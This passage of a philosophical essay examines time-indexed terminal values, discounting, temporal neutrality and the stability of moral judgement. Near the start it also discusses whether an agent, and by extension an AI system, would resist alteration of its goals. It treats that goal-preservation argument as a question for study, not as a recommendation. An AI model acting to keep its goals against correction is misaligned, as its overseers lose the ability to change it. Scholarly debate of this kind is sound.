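But the requirement also leaves the agent a way out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality*, on the "wide-scope" reading an incoherent agent can become coherent by intending the means, by dropping the end, or by giving up its belief that the means is necessary. A cup-maker that stopped wanting cups on the spot would therefore comply. (One objection to this reading is that the three responses don't seem equally rational. Giving up the belief seems worse than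 either of the others.)

The timing argument is therefore more convincing for an agent that drops a goal instantly than for one that lets it expire on a known date. But an agent that wanted only cups would have no reason to drop that goal, even instantly.

We could also question the step from "no time at which the agent is irrational" to "not irrational". Andreou (2023) discusses a claim by the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum that someone can be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment during it. For example, a man who wants to write a book may reasonably take any particular day off, because one day makes no difference, but if he takes every day off he will never write it. If Tenenbaum is right, the cup-maker could be irrational over December and January together even if we can't find a moment when it was irrational.

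Much of the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. One utility function counts cups, regardless of who wants them. An agent with this function loses 1,000 cups if someone alters the function. Another function gives the agent a point for each month in which it gets what it wants at the time. This agent has no reason to resist the alteration, because it can get what it wants in January either way. But it has a reason to adopt whatever goal is easiest to achieve, such as wanting January to have 31 days. When we say that an agent wants cups, we usually mean something like the first function, and the standard argument for goal preservation seems sound for such an agent.

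### Why assume that goals are fixed?

So far we have assumed that an agent has one definite terminal goal until the date on which it changes. The blogger nostalgebraist questioned this assumption in *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022). Writers on AI often picture an advanced system as having a "wrapper", an outermost process that serves a fixed terminal goal and decides which of the system's abilities to use. If the system has a routine for winning at chess, for instance, the wrapper decides when winning at chess would help. Nothing that happens inside the wrapper can change the goal.

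Nostalgebraist points out that humans don't have this structure. Our goals often change, and we often allow or even welcome this, whereas an agent with a wrapper would try to prevent it. Yet humans became far more capable than other apes, so great capability doesn't seem to require a wrapper. Nostalgebraist accepts that an agent that already has a wrapper will want to protect its goal, but says this doesn't explain why an agent would develop one.

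One possible explanation is that an agent with unstable goals has a reason, at each moment, to make its current goals last. If it succeeds, it will probably get more done than agents that keep changing direction, so stable agents may come to have more influence. The money pump gives some support to this, since the agent with alternating preferences for Friday's drink loses money until it settles on one drink or has no money left. But the pressure toward stability may be weak, because few agents meet a trader twice a day, and people whose goals change over the years usually manage well enough.

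A later comment on *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes the opposing view as a belief that a huge variety of possible systems feel a "gravitational attraction" towards fixed goals. The commenter thinks this attraction is tiny, if it exists at all, compared with the pull towards goals that people deliberately specify, because what a system learns depends so much on its training data. In another reply, a commenter suggests that real learning systems have something closer to a spread of possible goals, which depends strongly on the situation and changes as the systems meet new ones.

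What an agent wants can depend on its situation without any change in its terminal values, as hunger and tiredness show. Many of the changes nostalgebraist has in mind could also be changes in instrumental goals, but it would be hard to explain every change this way. For example, some people who had no interest in children adopt a child and come to care deeply about that child for its own sake.

### Choosing on behalf of several selves

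In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short summary of his book of the same name, the philosopher Richard Pettigrew uses becoming a parent as a central example of a choice that a person knows is likely to change her values. Emigration is another, because people's values tend to move towards those of the society they join. Normally we choose by consulting our values, but here we have to decide whether to consult the ones we have now or the ones we will have later.

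Pettigrew proposes that a person think of herself as a group of past, present and future selves. The present self makes decisions on behalf of the group, and will soon hand this power to the next self. It owes something to future selves because its decisions affect them. It may also owe something to past selves if their sacrifices put it where it is now. It may be allowed to give its own values a bit more weight than theirs.

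Pettigrew's summary contains no figures, so suppose a woman rates her two options from 0 to 10. Her past self saved for years in order to travel. Her present self slightly prefers to remain child-free. If she adopts, her future self will be devoted to the child, and if she doesn't, her values will stay as they are. She gives the three selves weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4:

| Option | Past self | Present self | Future self | Weighted total |
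|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 3 | 5 | 9 | 0.3 + 2.5 + 3.6 = 6.4 |
| Stay child-free | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.6 + 3.0 + 2.4 = 6.0 |

She should therefore adopt, even though at present she would rather not. We can treat the cup-maker in the same way. If it gives its January self a weight of w and its December self the remaining 1 − w, preparing the factory costs 10 × (1 − w) and gains 100 × w, so it should prepare if w is greater than 1/11. (An agent that really cares about nothing but cups won't be moved by what it owes to its January self, but most people care about more than one thing.)

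One objection is that the answer depends on the weights, which Pettigrew concedes his argument doesn't determine. If the woman gives her present self 0.7 and her future self 0.2, adopting scores only 5.6 and she should stay child-free. With the past self's weight at 0.1, adopting scores higher whenever the future self's weight is above 0.3. Two people with the same history and prospects could both follow Pettigrew's advice and make opposite choices. He might reply that we are also unsure how much weight to give other people, but still think we should give them some.

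Giving extra weight to the present self is also a problem because a different self is present each time the agent decides. Suppose the agent with the drinks voucher gives its current values a weight of 0.6 and its other values 0.4, and feels equally strongly about coffee in the morning and tea at night. It then favours coffee by 0.6 to 0.4 in the morning, and tea by the same margin at night. If that difference is worth more than 10p, the agent pays for every swap, just as it did before it considered its other self. To stop losing money to the trader, it would have to give its morning values the same weight at night as in the morning.

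## Whether moral intuition assumes that dates do not matter

An agent that gives its morning and evening values the same weights at every hour no longer treats the moment of choice as special. Many people would say that morality requires something similar, because they think an act that is wrong on Monday is also wrong on Tuesday if the circumstances are the same. We can call this assumption the moral axiom. People rarely argue for it and may not notice that they hold it, but anyone who takes it for granted is likely to find time-indexed terminal values absurd before hearing any argument about them.

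In the axiom, "in the same circumstances" has to mean "the same apart from the date". If the date itself counted as a circumstance, no two days would ever have the same circumstances and the axiom would forbid nothing. An act can still be wrong on one day and harmless on another without breaking the axiom, as long as something other than the date has changed. If you promised to have lunch with a friend on Monday, staying at home is wrong on Monday and harmless on Tuesday. If a country switches from driving on the left to driving on the right at midnight, keeping left is safe one day and reckless the next.

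### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The moral axiom is about which acts are wrong. Temporal neutrality is about goods and harms, and says that when one occurs does not in itself alter how much it matters. Time invariance is about choices, and says that an agent's ranking of dated outcomes depends only on their delays. An agent can satisfy one of these while breaking another:

| Agent | Moral axiom | Temporal neutrality | Time invariance |
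|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the weight of pleasures and pains by 0.9 for each day of delay, but thinks theft equally wrong on any day | Satisfies | Breaks | Satisfies |
| Gives pleasures and pains the same weight on every date, but thinks paid work is wrong on Saturdays and refuses it | Breaks | Satisfies | Breaks |
| Agrees about pleasures, pains and Saturdays, but ignores its scruples and takes whichever job pays most | Breaks | Satisfies | Satisfies |

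The agent that refuses Saturday work breaks time invariance in the same way as the earlier agent that counted Saturdays double. If it is offered £60 for a job the next day or £80 for one the day after that, it chooses the £60 job when asked on Thursday but the £80 job when asked on Friday.

This agent might object that it doesn't break the moral axiom. Perhaps it thinks work is wrong on Saturdays because God has commanded people to rest then, and it would work on Saturdays if he had commanded rest on Sundays instead. In that case the commandment is the relevant circumstance. The agent breaks the axiom only if it thinks the day itself makes work wrong.

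### Relying on the axiom without noticing

Suppose somebody hears that an agent has the terminal value "be asleep at 23:00". She asks why 23:00 should matter, and the only answers she can think of are that the agent is tired by then or has to get up early. She concludes that the agent must really value its health. She may be right about this agent, but she never considered the possibility that the hour matters to it for no further reason. Her reasoning seems to be something like this:

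1. Moral principles mention dates only as a stand-in for circumstances.
2. An agent's terminal values are like its moral principles.
3. So its terminal values mention dates only as a stand-in for circumstances.

The comparison with moral principles is doubtful and needs an argument. A woman who wants her birthday party on 14 March doesn't think that a party on 21 March would be wrong, or that other people should prefer the 14th. The moral axiom could be true of every act without having any bearing on which parties she may want.

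The axiom can also look like a truth of logic, though it isn't one. A rule against working on Saturdays contains no contradiction. Somebody who accepts it may be mistaken about morality, but we can't show this by logic alone. Yet *When the future feels worse than the past* (2010), by the psychologist Eugene Caruso, begins with "Logically, an unethical behavior performed yesterday should also be unethical if performed tomorrow."

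### Impartiality between moments

Temporal neutrality has had more explicit defenders. The philosophy paper *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality* traces it through Spinoza and Adam Smith to the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. John Rawls, who agreed with Sidgwick, wrote that rationality implies "an impartial concern for all parts of our life". Rawls allowed that we may give a present advantage more weight because it is more certain, and that we should consider how our capacity for enjoyment will change. For instance, a man of 30 can reasonably go mountaineering now instead of at 80. But Rawls thought we shouldn't prefer a smaller good to a larger one simply because it is nearer.

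Frank Ramsey went further in 1928. He helped invent the theory of discounted utility, but called discounting utility over time "ethically indefensible". Ramsey was writing about how much a society should save, whereas Sidgwick's principle, as Rawls describes it, concerns the parts of one life. We could accept one view without the other. For example, we might think that a smoker is entitled to neglect his own old age but not his grandchildren's.

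Neutrality allows us to feel differently about different dates. Parfit suggests that the excitement that mounts in a theatre as the lights go down is a bias towards the near. A defender of neutrality can reply that the play matters just as much a week earlier, but that there is more point in paying attention to it when it is about to start. Similarly, it makes sense to run from a bomb when it is about to explode.

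Neutrality is also compatible with caring about birthdays. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, discusses Robert Strotz's example of wanting champagne delivered on his birthday and valuing it much less if it came late. Callender says that a neutralist can accept this preference because the birthday matters, not its position in time. He suggests that if we moved the birthday along with the delivery, Strotz should arguably stop caring about the old date.

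This gives us another way to test our earlier example of a time-indexed value, the woman who wants her party on 14 March. Suppose she learns that a clerk wrote down the wrong date and she was really born on 21 March. If she moves the party, she wanted to celebrate the anniversary of her birth, and the 14th mattered only because she thought it was that anniversary. If she still wants the 14th, for no further reason, she cares about the date itself. The example is therefore convincing only if she keeps the 14th, and many people would probably move the party.

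### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In 1984 Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he is indifferent to any pain he will feel on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday, but when Tuesday comes, he minds his pain as much as anyone would. Most readers find him irrational, and we could take this to show that a date can't be a reason to care less about pain.

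But the man is peculiar in two ways. He treats an arbitrary date as important and, separately, his ranking of the same two pains depends on when he compares them. Let the agony count as 10 and the ache as 1. On Monday he treats Tuesday's agony as 0, so he would pay to have it instead of the ache. On Tuesday he treats it as 10, so he would pay to swap back, which leaves him open to a money pump. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post on the example, compares him to a person at war with himself, whose earlier selves plot to make his Tuesday self suffer while the Tuesday self tries to undo the plot.

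To isolate the effect of the date, we can suppose that he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain on every day, including Tuesdays. He then always gives every Tuesday a weight of 0, so he is time-consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. If he is still irrational, it must be for a reason other than time-inconsistency.

The philosopher Sharon Street argues that this second man isn't obviously irrational once we imagine him in detail. According to the blog post, she calls him Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle. Every Tuesday he still feels pain but is calmly detached from it, like a Buddhist monk walking over hot coals, so he doesn't suffer in the usual way. It then seems sensible for him to book a painful operation for a Tuesday.

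The blog post objects that Indy isn't indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If we locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice one morning that he no longer minded pain and infer that it was Tuesday. His indifference to pain would come before his belief about the date. A circumstance that happens to follow the calendar therefore explains his preference, just as a body clock explains why the tired agent goes to bed.

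So the post asks us to imagine a third man, whose psychology is the same every day and who discounts Tuesday's pain only because it falls on a Tuesday. If he wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, his pain would be as agonising as on any other day. The post then offers a choice between two experiences:

- On Tuesday, a machine gives him intense suffering, after first making him believe that it is Wednesday.
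- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

The third man chooses Tuesday, by definition. The post argues that Street has a problem whichever option Indy chooses. If he picks Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays, and only seemed indifferent because he normally doesn't suffer then. If he picks Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good objection to using Indy to defend the third man. But the post's verdict that the third man is irrational rests on intuition. If that intuition comes from assuming that dates can't matter in themselves, we can't use it to support the assumption. A Humean can say that the third man has a strange and unfortunate value but has made no mistake. We might still pity him, or refuse to help him book the operation.

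### Whether an arbitrary value is irrational

One participant in a forum debate tried to argue, without relying on intuition, that arbitrary terminal values are irrational. The participant reasoned that we should prefer simple theories to complicated ones, other things being equal, so perhaps we should prefer simple goals too. A terminal value that arbitrarily singles out Tuesdays, for example, would then be irrational in the same way as an ad hoc scientific theory.

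Another participant replied that an agent could coherently aim for good experiences on every day but Tuesday, and that Parfit's man went wrong by valuing the same Tuesday differently at different times. The first participant accepted that the example was bad and proposed replacing it with a person who values only the lives of people born within five miles of the Leaning Tower of Pisa. This person never changes their mind, but the first participant thought we could still criticise such an arbitrary goal. The other participant answered that they would oppose the goal because it conflicted with their own, not because it was irrational, and that they were happy with arbitrary goals that agreed with theirs.

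The comparison with scientific theories seems weak. An exception for Tuesdays would give us a reason to doubt a theory of gravity, because nothing we know suggests that gravity changes on Tuesdays. A goal doesn't describe anything, so it can't turn out to be false. Ordinary affection also involves distinctions that look arbitrary from outside. A father cares more about one particular child than about thousands of similar children, and few people think he should simplify his values by caring about all of them equally. It would be fairer to ask the Tuesday man what is special about Tuesdays, but if he says "nothing", we still have to ask whether a terminal value needs a reason.

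### From neutrality to exponential discounting

Callender derives exponential discounting from temporal neutrality, which is surprising because Sidgwick and Ramsey opposed discounting. He wants to explain why economists treat this form of discounting as rational. Their usual reason is that other forms lead to preference reversals. But the exponential form comes from the stationarity axiom, which concerns preferences at a single evaluation time, while a reversal involves preferences at two evaluation times. Stationarity also isn't very appealing in itself, because a reasonable taste for variety, like the wine drinker's, can violate it.

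Callender therefore looks for more basic principles, using two ways of locating an event in time that the philosopher John McTaggart distinguished in 1908. We can say that the event is past, present or future, which changes as time passes. Or we can say that it is earlier or later than some other event, which never changes. The dentist's appointment was in the future yesterday and will be in the past tomorrow, but it always comes after breakfast. Callender's argument goes as follows:

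1. Tensed neutrality: it shouldn't matter to your preferences whether an event is past, present or future.
2. So your ranking of two dated outcomes should stay the same as the present moves. This is time consistency.
3. Tenseless neutrality: it shouldn't matter where events lie on the calendar.
4. So your ranking should stay the same if we move you and both outcomes along the calendar together. This is time invariance.
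5. Time consistency and time invariance together imply stationarity, as Halevy proved.
6. Stationarity and the other standard axioms imply an exponential discount function, or no discounting at all.

Suppose an agent multiplies the value of a good by 0.9 for each day of delay. Offered 100 on one day or 105 on the next, it always takes the 100, because it values the later good at only 105 × 0.9 = 94.5. It makes the same choice whenever we ask and whatever the dates are, so it passes both of Callender's tests for neutrality. Yet it prefers a smaller good to a larger one merely because the smaller one comes sooner, which Rawls said a rational person wouldn't do.

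Callender thinks the tensed version captures what Sidgwick and others cared about most, because Sidgwick wanted to stop people from giving in to the impulses of the moment. His advice was about sacrificing now for the sake of later, not about sacrificing in 2027 for the sake of 2032. Callender may be right about Sidgwick's motive, but Sidgwick's neutrality, as Rawls summarizes it, also excludes "something's being earlier or later" as a reason for caring more about it. Callender's two conditions don't exclude this. They require only that the ranking of two outcomes survive a move that keeps the interval between them fixed, so the agent can care about the interval as much as it likes.

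Callender recognises a stricter form of neutrality, in which the times of the two outcomes make no difference and the only permissible discount rate is zero. He sets it aside because economists assume that some discounting is needed to stop future outcomes from swamping present ones, though he says the stricter form deserves study. It seems closer to what Sidgwick and Ramsey meant. Callender's argument is still informative, but it relies on a weaker idea than the one that made neutrality attractive.

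Its premises are also open to question. People change, as Pettigrew's work on changing selves emphasises. Callender used to prefer chocolate to coffee ice cream but no longer does, and he sees no reason why his old preference should count in favour of chocolate. Time invariance is even less plausible at first sight, because anniversaries, wars and financial crises make one date different from another.

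Callender considers two ways to rescue time invariance. The first is to restrict it to "pure" time preferences, which exclude every other reason dates matter, but he finds this unpromising. He prefers a proposal by the philosopher Katie Steele, in which preferences about calendar dates belong in the utility of the outcome, while preferences about nearness to the present can go in a separate discount function. Champagne on a birthday is then a better outcome than champagne the day after, and time invariance applies only to the discount function.

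This proposal lets an agent have time-indexed terminal values without breaking any rule about discounting. It amounts to using the function u(s, t) from our discussion of equivalence, which makes the date part of what the agent values. Only preferences that reverse just because time has passed remain suspicious.

### Earlier goods in a growing universe

In *The Sooner the Better*, Saad defends favouring earlier goods by appealing to the nature of time, whereas most defences rely on risk, growth or human psychology. According to the growing block theory, the past and the present exist but the future doesn't, so reality (the "block") gets bigger as time passes. If you eat a bowl of blueberries at dawn rather than in the afternoon, the event joins the block earlier and stays there from then on.

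Saad first supposes that an infallible oracle has told him these things:

- The growing block theory is true, and past events keep the value they had when they were present.
- Time will come to an end.
- If two good events are otherwise similar, the one that exists for longer is better.

He should then eat the blueberries at dawn, because the event of eating them will exist for longer. Saad then removes the oracle's assurances one at a time, and argues that a small credence in the theory is enough as long as no rival theory supports waiting just as strongly.

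A rival, the shrinking block theory, would support waiting. On this view, the future exists and events drop out of existence as they become past, so a later event exists for longer. Saad finds this theory less plausible because it conflicts with the common view that the future is open and, unlike the growing block theory, has no past events to make statements about the past true. In some cosmological models, the future is also far longer than the past, which would give the growing block theory more influence on the total. On the other main theories, an event's date doesn't affect how long it exists. Saad argues that even if time never ends, eating earlier may be better and isn't worse.

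Suppose eating a bowl is worth 10, plus 0.1 for each day that the event exists if either block theory is true. If we give the growing block theory a credence of 1% and the shrinking block theory 0.1%, eating today instead of tomorrow gains 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 and loses 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001, so today's bowl is better by 0.0009. That would break a tie, but if tomorrow's bowl were better by just 0.001, it would be right to wait. Saad himself says that his argument doesn't come close to justifying a discount rate.

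He extends the argument to moral goods and says we should want bad events to happen later. A lie told on Tuesday would therefore be slightly less bad than the same lie told on Monday, because the harm would exist for one day less, though both lies could still be wrong.

One may doubt that a pleasure gets better by staying in the block. Nobody enjoys the blueberries for longer, and it would be odd to tell a patient that last year's toothache is still getting worse. Saad accepts that the theory makes it hard to justify relief when a pain is over, and his argument requires only a small chance that longer existence adds value. But even if he is right, his agent doesn't need a terminal value that mentions a date, because it wants good events to exist for as long as possible and eats early as a means to this.

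### Infinitely many generations

Neutrality between people who live at different times leads to a difficulty if there will be infinitely many generations. Suppose we want a welfare function that gives every possible future a number, with better futures getting higher numbers. We might ask it to satisfy two conditions:

- **Pareto:** if a change makes at least one generation better off and none worse off, the number goes up.
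- **Equal treatment:** if two generations swap their levels of welfare, the number stays the same.

The economists Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no such function exists. We can see why even in the simple case where each generation's welfare is either 0 or 1.

1. Assign a different fraction between 0 and 1 to each generation, so that every fraction is used: 1/2 to the first, 1/3 to the second, 2/3 to the third, and so on.
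2. For each number r between 0 and 1, take the future in which a generation has welfare 1 if its fraction is less than r, and 0 otherwise. Call this future F(r).
3. Raise the first generation that has 0 in F(r) to 1, and call the result F⁺(r). By Pareto, F⁺(r) gets a higher number than F(r).
4. Now take a larger number s. Infinitely many generations have 1 in F(s) but 0 in F(r). If the generation we raised is one of them, F(s) is better than F⁺(r) by Pareto. If it isn't, let it swap welfare with one of them in F⁺(r). Equal treatment says the swap changes nothing, and F(s) is then better by Pareto.
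5. So the gap between the numbers for F(r) and F⁺(r) lies entirely below the gap for F(s) and F⁺(s). Each gap contains a fraction, and no two gaps contain the same one.
6. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there can't be a separate fraction for every r.

An agent that cares about infinitely many generations and has a utility function in our sense therefore has to give something up. It could give up equal treatment by discounting later generations. Suppose it weights each generation at 0.9 times the one before. All the generations after the first hundred are then worth less than 0.0003 in total, so nothing that happens to them can outweigh raising the first generation from 0 to 1, which is worth 1. Economists call this a dictatorship of the present.

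Alternatively, the agent could rank futures without giving them numbers. For example, it could prefer one future to another if total welfare up to some date is higher and no generation after that date is worse off. This rule satisfies both conditions, but it leaves many pairs of futures unranked. With finitely many generations, the agent can add up their welfare with equal weights. The theorem therefore shows that neutrality has drawbacks in an infinite world, but not that an agent has any reason to care about particular dates.

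### Judging the past and the future

Philosophers may share the moral axiom even if it is not common among other people. Caruso tested a version of it by asking people to judge the same act either as a past event or as a future one. *Moral self-judgment is stronger for future than past actions* (Sjåstad and Baumeister, 2019) reports that participants in six of Caruso's studies judged wrongs more harshly if they lay in the future. In a seventh, participants thought a future donation was more generous than an identical past one, even though inflation would make the future one worth less.

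Caruso's explanation is that emotions prepare us to act, so we feel more about things that haven't happened yet, and these feelings guide our moral judgements. Sjåstad and Baumeister found the same pattern when people judged themselves. In four studies with 915 participants, people thought they should get more blame for future misdeeds than for past ones, and more credit for future good deeds. Expected emotions and concern for reputation partly accounted for this.

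These people's judgements conflict with the axiom only if they thought that the circumstances were the same. Burns, Caruso and Bartels point out that the future is usually more uncertain than the past and easier to control. In three studies, they found that people see the same behaviour as more intentional if it will happen than if it has happened, and that this helps explain why they want to punish future behaviour more. Somebody who thinks tomorrow's theft would be more deliberate than yesterday's can judge it more harshly and still hold the axiom.

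A threat of punishment may also prevent a future theft, but not a past one. And whether an act is past or future is a separate question from its date. Caruso's results give us no reason to expect that people asked on Sunday would say a theft on Monday would be worse than one on Tuesday.

People seem to reject tensed neutrality about their own pain. In another of Parfit's examples, you wake up in hospital and don't remember whether you had a four-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation tomorrow. Most people hope they have already had the longer one, although it means more pain in their lives overall. *Future bias in action*, an experimental study, reports that this preference was still substantial when participants could affect the past in the imagined scenarios, and that participants thought the preference was correct. Philosophers who call it irrational therefore can't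 claim that everyone implicitly agrees with them.

### Lives saved now and later

After two American government agencies disagreed about whether to give less weight to lives that a programme would save further in the future, Cropper, Aydede and Portney studied whether people care less about those who will live later. They interviewed random samples of people about trade-offs between lives saved at different times, with delays of 5 to 100 years. The answers implied that people discounted later lives, but at a lower annual rate when the delay was longer.

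For example, somebody might regard saving one life today as equal to saving two in ten years or eight in a hundred. The first comparison implies a discount factor of about 0.93 a year, and the second about 0.98. If she cared less about people the later they lived, her discounting would be unusual, because the annual factor would depend on the length of the delay. But she may just doubt that a programme lasting a century will save anyone.

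Frederick (2003), in *Measuring Intergenerational Time Preference*, studied how much such results depend on the question. He gave 401 people different versions of a survey. Their apparent preference for current generations varied widely between versions, and many versions showed no such preference. Frederick suggests that only some of the questions make people think of uncertainty and similar considerations.

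His results make it hard to treat the earlier answers as evidence that people value future lives less for their own sake. Somebody who expects medicine to improve could want the government to choose a programme that saves 100 people now over one that saves 200 in fifty years, and still say, if asked, that a death in fifty years would be as bad as a death today. But a survey in which people show no preference for the present doesn't prove that they are neutral either, since its wording may have made them forget something they care about.

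Moral concern can even increase with distance in time. The psychologists Agerström and Björklund reported in 2009 that people are more committed to helping others when the occasion is further off. We would expect the opposite if people discounted all moral goods, though the finding may only show that promises are easier to make when we don't have to keep them soon.

### Expecting stability and showing it

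We don't mind if a friend orders pasta one day and pizza the next, but if he says the death penalty is wrong one day and that it isn't the next, we expect him to give a reason. Experiments have found that people think leaders who abandon a moral position are hypocritical and less worthy of support. People also believe that a change in their moral values would change who they are. So we expect moral judgements to be stable, whether or not they actually are.

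In *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, Surdina and Sanborn (2017) asked 80 psychology students the same moral questions about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity six times within about 25 minutes. The students answered by moving a slider, so that they couldn't repeat a remembered number. Surdina and Sanborn excluded 14 students who failed attention checks.

The average answers changed after the first round, when the questions were new, and then stayed about the same, but each student's answers kept varying. Surdina and Sanborn wanted to know whether this was more than careless use of the slider. They found that answers about harm and fairness varied in one way, and answers about loyalty, authority and purity in another. They conclude that people's moral values themselves vary from moment to moment, even without new information.

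That conclusion is rather strong for a study of 66 students of similar age and background. The changes weren't large, and on a standard measure that penalises complicated models, the study's preferred model scored only slightly better than one with a single source of noise (70,951 against 70,960, where lower is better). Students might also have used the slider differently for questions they felt strongly about.

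In another experiment, 288 people, nearly all of them British, judged six dilemmas in which someone could cause one person's death to save five others. They judged the same dilemmas again six to eight days later, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint of the seven-point scale, from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, out of a maximum of 1.

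The researchers checked whether people had changed their minds for good reasons. If they had, we would expect the new judgements to last. But when 241 participants came back for a third session, those who had already changed a judgement were more likely to change again. Only 16% said they had changed their minds after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas, and these people accounted for about 17% of the changed ratings. Some of the remaining changes may be measurement error, since a person can move from 5 to 6 on a scale without thinking anything new. A move across the middle of the scale is harder to dismiss as error, though a tired or distracted participant could make one.

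None of this shows that people reject the moral axiom, because the axiom is about the date of the act, and in these experiments the act stayed the same while the evaluation time changed. A woman can judge on one Monday that it is wrong to sacrifice one person for five, and on the next Monday that it is right, without thinking that the date mattered. If we showed her both answers, she would probably say that one was a mistake. She would be relying on the axiom, even though her judgement had changed without a reason.

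To find out whether someone holds the axiom that dates do not matter, we would have to ask her in one sitting to judge the same sacrifice on two future dates, with everything else equal. She rejects the axiom if she gives different verdicts and stands by them after we point out that only the date changed, but if she corrects one of them, she holds it, however often she changes her mind about the sacrifice itself.
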